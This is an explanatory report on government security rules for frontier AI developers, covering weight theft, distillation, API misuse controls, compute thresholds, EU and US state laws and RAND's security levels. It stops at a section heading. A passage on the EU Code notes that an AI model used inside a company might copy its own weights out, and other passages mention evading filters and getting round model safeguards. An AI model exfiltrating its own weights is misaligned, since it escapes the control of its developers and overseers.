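# Government Security Requirements for Frontier AI Developers: Security Plans, Response to Leaks, and Controls on API Misuse

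## What an AI developer has to protect, and how it can be lost

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models themselves on servers they control. Government security requirements oblige these companies to guard their models against theft, limit what customers do with them, and act and report when something leaks. The European Union and some US states have written such duties into law. Much of the subject is ordinary computer security, except that a very large investment ends up in a file that someone can copy, and the copy may harm people who have no connection to the company.

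### Weights, and access without weights

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result into the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights, over a huge amount of text, until the results are good.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study *Securing AI Model Weights* on this file because it combines the results of computing power, data and improvements in method. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights independently needs all three. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computers to run the model on. It may be possible to work out the architecture from the file itself. RAND's cost figures are now old, but they show how much less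 it costs to run a model than to train one. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). At that rate, a thief could have generated more than ten trillion words for less than the cost of training.

A copy is still worth somewhat less than the training run, because it becomes outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a competitor can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computation. This loss of value hardly matters to someone who wants to use the model now or do harm with it.

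Most customers never handle the weights. They use an API, an online interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can log it, refuse it, cap the number a customer sends, replace the model with a safer version or close the account. It can also offer some capabilities only to certain customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026 but reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers at first, because the model had reached what the company calls a "critical" threshold.

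Nobody can impose such terms on a person who holds the weights. That person can run the model in private, without logs or filters, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, has given up this control on purpose. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

The API also makes the weights harder to guard. Customers expect answers at all hours, so a developer cannot keep the weights on computers with no outside connection. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, and copying that much data is easier to notice. Defenders also benefit because most work with a model does not require anyone to read the raw file.

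### The other secrets

Training methods are smaller and harder to contain. One method may exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of several researchers. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a basic component of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

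A thief can use stolen weights at once but gains only a single model, whereas a stolen method yields nothing until somebody with chips, data and good engineers applies it, after which it can improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but their lead would have grown with each model they built using it.

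Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, matter because they can give access to everything else the developer has to protect, but the developer can replace them quickly. A leak of safeguard details is harder to fix. Someone who knows what triggers a filter can write requests that avoid triggering it, and rebuilding the filter takes longer than changing a password. Unreleased models need at least as much protection as released ones because they are often more capable and their safeguards may be unfinished.

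A developer also has to protect dangerous findings, which are things its researchers learn with a model's help that would do damage in the wrong hands. The clearest case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency for making and breaking codes, announced with two other federal cyber offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged those who run national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptography researcher who called the warning "quite rare".

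Three days later, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the public and had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began to strengthen the safeguards that keep models from helping anyone devise new attacks on widely used cryptography. Neither company cited a legal duty to do any of this.

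Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in service, which is probably why the company felt free to publish.

*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, in December, the lack of detail about the research fed rumours that common encryption methods were broken and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Secrecy also gives only limited protection. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third may do so without stealing anything. Keeping the finding secret gives the owners of computer systems more time to replace the affected cryptography,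 but this helps only if they use that time to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish that work on their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The government may want more control than this. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose slowing legitimate research, arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

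### Three kinds of loss

Suppose an intruder tricks an engineer into giving up a password and spends six weeks copying a model's weights in small pieces. By the time the developer notices, the model is running in a data centre abroad. The developer can shut the intruder out but cannot recall the copy, which will work for as long as anyone keeps it. By 2024 RAND knew of one such irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Action after the theft can warn likely victims and perhaps identify the culprit, but only defences built beforehand can prevent the theft. A government that worries about theft therefore has to examine those defences before anything goes wrong.

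A rival can imitate a model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. Suppose it opens four hundred accounts under different names, pays to ask the model ten million questions and trains its own model on the answers. It does not get the weights, but its model may perform much like the original on the subjects the questions covered. The loss builds up gradually, and the developer can stop it by closing the accounts, although the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on how soon the developer realises that one customer controls all the accounts.

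Customers can misuse a model without stealing anything from the developer. Suppose a customer with a real name and a paid subscription asks for code to break into a hospital's billing system. The developer can refuse, close the account and give its records to the police. If the customer turns out to be an innocent security tester, the developer can reopen the account the next day. However, a banned customer may return under another name, which is one reason for know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies a person's identity before giving or expanding access. Closing the account also doesn't help a hospital whose systems the customer has already entered.

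Losing the weights also undermines every control on customers, because those controls depend on the developer deciding who runs the model. A banned customer who obtains a copy of leaked weights can run the model without the filters, logs or identity checks. This justifies the strictest controls on the weights, but the API still needs protection because misuse through an ordinary account takes far less skill than stealing terabytes from a guarded network.

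### Whether governments should intervene

A developer has good reasons of its own to guard its weights, since it sells access to them and competitors would like to have them. Jason Clinton, nine months into his job as Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that "protecting that one file" took up almost half of his working time. Several developers have also published security commitments that no law required, and the largest developers have the money and expertise to carry them out.

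A company's own reasons for investing in security may not be strong enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in fields that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes had concluded that market forces alone did not produce enough protection. One explanation is that a breach can hurt outsiders more than it hurts the company.

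In a hypothetical case, a security measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $400 million, the measure saves it $20 million on average, so rejecting the measure makes financial sense. If the same theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the measure is worth $120 million to everyone together, more than twice its price. The developer still has no financial reason to buy it, because it will not have to pay for the damage to others.

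In the case of cyberattacks, it is fairly clear who those other people might be. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A theft of model weights would give the same kind of capability to people whom no developer could cut off, though the letter was not about stolen weights.

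Competition makes the problem worse. A company in a race may see security as a delay, and it has even less reason to accept the delay if it expects its rivals not to. Mitch and colleagues note that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax approach to safety and security that came from a wish not to slow down. A common rule reduces the disadvantage of accepting the delay, provided each company trusts the regulator to enforce the rule on the others. The American electricity industry first relied on voluntary compliance. Its own standards body, NERC, could not enforce its reliability and security rules, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for enforcement powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

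One objection to strict security requirements is that they are expensive, and small companies can afford them less easily than large ones, so they may keep newcomers out. This objection is much weaker if the law covers only the few companies at the frontier. Another objection is that strict rules may slow American developers while competitors in China work without them. But the rules can also protect the American developers' lead, because a foreign competitor that obtained stolen model weights would avoid the cost of training.

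The objection that rules quickly become outdated is harder to answer. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that such rules soon fall behind the technology and encourage box-ticking. For example, an independent review that Mitch and colleagues cite found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer thought it relevant to them.

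Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly build up regulators' expertise. They would probably add more detailed rules later. They assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That seems right, but judging practices also requires people who understand the systems, and Schuett and colleagues list limited expertise as one of regulators' weaknesses.

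Neither side has much evidence. There is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing grave public harm, and Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the older regimes to tell which had produced the best security. They think the choice depends largely on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become. The December disclosure counts in favour of intervention. Models the public had never used had found weaknesses serious enough for the NSA to issue a warning, and the government learned of those weaknesses because two companies decided to report them.

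## Which developers to cover and what legal authority to use

A government that decides to intervene must choose which companies its security rules will cover and what legal authority to use to enforce them. Each choice limits the other. For example, a purchasing rule covers only companies that sell to the government, and an export rule does not apply to a model that stays in the country.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

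California, New York and Illinois classify developers by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and takes on most of the duties.

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 50 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need proportionately fewer.

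The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. Roughly, these are models whose capabilities rival those of the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

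Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue and heavy investor funding trains the model described above, then sells access to it in Chicago and Paris. In Illinois it is a frontier developer, so it must publish a short transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Because it is not a large frontier developer, it does not have to hire an auditor or publish how it protects its weights. In the EU it must meet all of the Act's requirements for systemic-risk models, including those on cybersecurity. If it had stopped training after 20 trillion tokens, it would have used 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and the EU Act would still apply but none of the three state laws would.

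The gap in Illinois is hard to defend on security grounds, since the start-up's revenue makes no difference to a thief. Revenue tests exist to spare small companies, but a company that can pay for such a training run is not small in the usual sense. Performing 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented for $2 an hour each and running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

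Which developers a compute threshold covers depends on its wording as well as the number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. This rule might also cover a small company that downloads a huge open-weight model and retrains it slightly. It is unclear whether it does, because the act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and the small company has used very little. A cloud provider that only stores another company's weights has no duties as a frontier developer, even though a thief could steal them from its servers. The act does not cover government laboratories.

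Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 after about 27 months. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Illinois's emergency management agency will recommend updates to the state's law every year from 2029, but only the legislature can make them.

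California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have protections against theft in place before training began, and to be able to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold. The main difference is in the duties, which centre on disclosure.

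Newsom's objection has some merit for misuse, since a small model trained on biological data might do harm. It is weaker for theft, because thieves have the most reason to want the most expensive weights. A computation threshold is a crude way to identify those weights, but a company can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it, and nobody has to agree first on how dangerous the model will be.

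### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues used their study of older security regimes to design three regimes for AI, and also considered a fourth option of having none. Under the strictest, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute inside the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, submit security plans matched to each model's risk level, and wait for approval and inspection. The institute could suspend a developer's operations.

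Another design would use federal purchasing, extending FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for use by federal agencies, so that agencies could buy only from developers with approved security. In the industry-led design, a consortium would write the standards, list certified companies in a public registry, and enforce the standards mainly through decertification and bad publicity. Under self-regulation, companies would choose their own practices while the government helped with standards, intelligence about attackers, penetration testing and staff vetting.

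| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements about hypothetical regimes, and each regime could turn out better or worse depending on who runs it. Still, certification scores higher than self-regulation on security and compliance and the same on burden, so a government that wants to limit the burden on industry has little reason to choose self-regulation instead. But certification requires the industry to organise itself, and Mitch and colleagues think the incentives to join would be weak.

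Only the government-enforced design is meant to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services. Members would probably leave a voluntary scheme that demanded such protection. The four designs do not include export controls, which the US government has also tried.

### Statutes in Europe and three American states

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act does not define "adequate". The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

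Signing the Code is voluntary, but refusing does not remove a company's duties under Article 55. A company that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that declines to sign must convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights.

American state laws require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, among other topics. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own commitments, but no official decides how strong the protection must be. A developer can therefore comply fully with a modest plan, though customers and journalists can read it.

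Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template that has become a national standard in practice because developers offer their models in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The template is the better description of the rules on weight security. The laws differ more on audits, whistleblower protections and deadlines for reporting incidents.

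Sources disagree even on the thresholds in New York's law. Levi and colleagues report that it applies only above $100 million in computing costs and counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 victims. Davis Wright Tremaine, working from the amended act, treats New York's definitions as virtually identical to those of Illinois, with a threshold of 50 victims. New York overhauled its law in 2026, and Levi and colleagues' figures probably come from the earlier version. Compliance officers should use the amended text, S.8828.

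Illinois phases in its duties. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. The framework and yearly audit are required from 1 January 2028. The act sets no later date for transparency or incident reports, so those duties appear to begin when it takes effect in 2027. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 or later has 90 days from the day it qualifies to arrange its audit.

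### Buying power and export licences

A government can also set conditions as a customer. Section 1513 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks including theft and insider threats, and build on the security rules that defence contractors already follow. The department can write the standards into its contracts.

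The more a company wants the government's business, the better this method works. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. If several developers share that sum, each can afford to refuse terms it finds too expensive. Access to classified work and the prestige of a defence contract may matter more than the money. A buyer can also ask for much stronger protection than a legislature would impose on every developer, because the buyer is paying for it.

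Officials can use export controls without a new law. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods and technologies, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department added model weights to the list. Its AI Diffusion rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models. Companies based in the United States or a group of close allies could move weights between many countries without a licence if they met security requirements. Data centres elsewhere faced much tighter limits.

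The rule would have used a trade restriction to set a security standard, because a company would have had to protect its best model properly abroad in order to run it there. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

The idea returned in a narrower form in June 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Such a letter tells a single company that a particular item needs a licence. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. An earlier rule also covered model weights, but nobody ever had to comply with it.

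Officials can issue such a letter quickly and aim it precisely, but they can withdraw it just as quickly. That makes it useful in an emergency but a poor foundation for a security programme that takes years to build. Officials issued this letter because researchers had got past the models' safeguards, although nobody had stolen any weights. Licences control where a company sends its model, so they don't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the company's servers and stealing it.

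### Voluntary agreements

In 2026 the US government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation from developers. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order titled, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary framework through which developers give federal agencies access to their models before release so the agencies can assess national security risks. Mills says the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

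The framework has not been made public. The White House shared its main points with a handful of technology companies, as IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), and the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test is easier to prepare for. But because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done what it promised, and developers that the White House did not brief cannot find out what officials expect.

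On 29 September 2026 the government and the companies went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the Accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired in December may start work before the standards are ready. The Accord covers only the companies that signed it and has no computation or revenue threshold, so a seventh company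 with an equally capable model has no obligations under it.

Two weeks before the Accord was signed, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for standards that the government sets and can enforce. One argument for the Accord is its speed. The White House agreed dates within about two months of the signing, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028.

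A voluntary standard can also gain legal force through state law. All three states let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In Illinois, that standard may be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, if the state's emergency management agency finds it at least as demanding on incident reports and independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois act. If the standards due in January are published as guidance and are strict enough, the Illinois attorney general could enforce a promise that a developer made to the White House.

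### What is in force, and from when

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Dates | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
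| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended by S.8828 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Effective 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (Public Act 104-0538) | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California |
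| Defence authorisation act for 2026, Section 1513 | Law; binds companies through contract terms | December 2025 | Companies that supply AI to the Defense Department |
| AI Diffusion rule | Rescinded | Issued January 2025; rescission announced 13 May 2025 | Exporters of closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Executive order on advanced AI | In force; participation is voluntary | June 2026 | Frontier developers that choose to take part |
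| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026; teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Six named companies |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendments left the security duty in Article 55 unchanged.

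The American state laws have faced more pressure. In December 2025 Trump warned states not to regulate AI, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order; only Congress or the courts can set one aside. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning, and Illinois passed its law a month later over the administration's strong opposition. Congress has not overridden any of the three laws.

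### Proposals for binding federal rules

For most of 2026, members of Congress who wanted federal rules were willing to give up state laws in exchange. A draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which also called for a federal framework. A company subject to several states' laws has an obvious interest in a single set of rules.

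By September the Senate was considering much stronger measures. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of an unsafe model. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The coalition behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter asked the Senate to set a national minimum and let states add to it. Opponents blocked a Senate AI bill on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, and the month ended without a law.

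In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risk and other harms. The committee released them as *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

The unsigned *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November, would change both the test for coverage and the source of authority. The government's standards body NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into levels by how dangerous they are and set safeguards for each level. The proposal cites as examples the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale.

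Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, with full access to buildings and models. They would check whether the safeguards fit each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks and could be liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious ones.

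A hazard scale would meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a small but dangerous model would rank high on it. The comparison with biosafety is imperfect, however, because a laboratory usually knows beforehand which germ it is handling, while a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. That testing often happens late in training, when the weights already need protection. A workable law would probably use the amount of computation to decide who must have basic security from the first day of training, and test results to decide who needs more.

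Three bills were before Congress or in draft by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. The July version, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The Frontier Act* (2026), used the same measure of catastrophic harm as the state laws, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.
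- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It too relies on independent verifiers. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, which suggests that the voluntary reviews already work rather like a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, against standards that the government sets.

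None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the June and September drafts. The bills that rely on outside verifiers partly resemble the industry certification that Mitch and colleagues describe, except that developers could not decline to take part.

Covering internal use matters a great deal for preventing theft, because a company may keep its most capable model to itself for months, and a law that applies only from release doesn't protect the weights during that time. Illinois covers part of this period because it defines a frontier developer by training, and the framework it requires must address unreleased weights. The SAFE AI Act would add a government inspector.

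It would also be slow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if the act became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after the first Illinois audits fall due. January is itself optimistic, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

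## Which attackers the protection must withstand

The EU AI Act calls for an "adequate" level of protection, but what is adequate depends on the attacker. A company prepared only for an amateur hacker and one prepared for a foreign intelligence service can both claim strong security. Until a requirement specifies which attackers the protection must withstand, developers can't tell what to build and auditors have no standard to test against.

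General security standards have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable, and perhaps useful, when a company mainly risks its own money. But it is a problem when a theft would harm the public, because one security team's unusual view of the threat then affects people who never agreed to it.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

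In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND sorted attacks into five classes and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop an attack of the third class or weaker. The definitions of the attack classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, describe the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
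|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access but fewer resources |
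| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access developed over decades |

The attacker's budget grows only tenfold from the third class to the fourth. The larger change is the backing of a government, which can intercept communications and protect its agents from prosecution. The leading states can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth.

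To work out what each security level needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use it. Eight methods were feasible for states but not for the first three classes, so a company that has only thought about criminals may not have considered them.

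SL1 is roughly what a business gets from a reputable cloud provider and ordinary commercial security products. RAND considers it sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the developer applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers, tracks every copy and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

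At SL3 the developer assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access. It therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and the ways software can access them. It also needs two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

SL4 requires four such layers. At the most critical points, the developer builds the limits into hardware rather than relying on software. Work becomes noticeably slower and less convenient.

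SL5 requires eight layers of protection. The weights, except for the copies that serve customers, must stay on a network with no outside connection and be protected as strongly as the US government's most secret information. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

Reaching a security level does not guarantee that a developer will stop every attack the level covers. Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop an attack, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most. The chance of a breach also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt is independent, a defence that stops 19 attempts in 20 is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14.

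### Who has stolen from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had permission to read confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, and he spent about a year copying them. According to the US Justice Department, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

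Other insiders have acted for commercial reasons. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret before he left to found a start-up, which Uber later bought. The irreversible model leaks that RAND counted by 2024 also involved people with legitimate access. Copies appeared online after Meta shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral gave a model to early customers.

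Ding and Levandowski were prosecuted for taking documents about technology, not the weights of a frontier model. Their cases still support the view, generally shared by RAND's experts, that insiders are a significant source of risk. Ding's case also shows that the threats from insiders and states can overlap. Economic espionage under American law means stealing for the benefit of a foreign government or its agents, so a state can benefit from a theft while spending almost nothing on it.

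Court cases are a biased sample, though, because prosecutors need a suspect within reach, and they can seldom reach a spy in another country. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record therefore probably understates how often states attack from outside.

### The attacker in the EU Code

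*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each developer that signs it to write a Security Goal stating which attackers its protection must withstand. These must include at least outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

The Code defines the outsiders as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description is almost word for word RAND's third class of attacker, so the EU minimum resembles SL3, but only in the attacker it assumes. A developer can meet the Code's goal without following RAND's list of measures for SL3, and it can replace many of the Code's measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

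The definition of insiders is broader than RAND's. It covers senior management, disgruntled staff and industrial spies who get hired, as well as accidental leaks. It also covers AI models, because a model used inside the company might copy its own weights out.

The Code does not set a minimum for protection against well-resourced states, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 address. However, under its glossary, everything listed after "including" is part of the minimum, and one such list contains "other expected threat actors". A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights therefore arguably has to name that service in its goal. This requirement is weak because the developer decides which attackers it expects. The Commission could narrow that freedom by stating publicly which states it thinks are trying to steal frontier models.

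The American state laws leave even more to the company, since they do not specify how capable an attacker it must stop.

Attackers may also find it easier to reach a minimum defined by people and money. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The Code's attacker is "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, so three people with good AI agents could qualify. Many more groups would then fit the same definition, and a defence that used to face a few serious attempts a year might face dozens.

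### What developers say they have reached

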